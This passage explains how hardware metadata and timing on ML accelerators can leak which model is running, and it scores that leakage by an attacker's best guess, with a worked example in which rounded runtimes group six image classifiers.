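Metadata is harmless if it doesn't vary with the secret. On an accelerator that doesn't skip zeros, for example, readable addresses can reveal an image classifier's layers but nothing about the user's picture. The owner therefore has to check separately whether each secret leaks.

In the test by Pouryousef and colleagues, the traffic revealed which of ten models was in use. All ten are free to download, so an attacker gains nothing by working out their structure, but which one a company uses may still be confidential.

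Boldyreva and colleagues propose measuring leakage by how much it helps an attacker achieve a particular goal. They score each of the attacker's guesses, calculate the best average score that the leakage allows, and compare it with the score against an ideal system that leaks nothing.

If an attacker wants to identify which of the six image classifiers from the traffic-shaping example is running, and all six are equally likely, a blind guess is right one time in six. With exact running times, the attacker is always right. Rounding the times up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 seconds puts the models into four groups, and the best guess is then right four times in six, which is poor protection for an owner who wants to hide which model is running. But if the attacker already knows the model is VGG-11 or VGG-16, the same rounding leaves them with a guess that is right only half the time.
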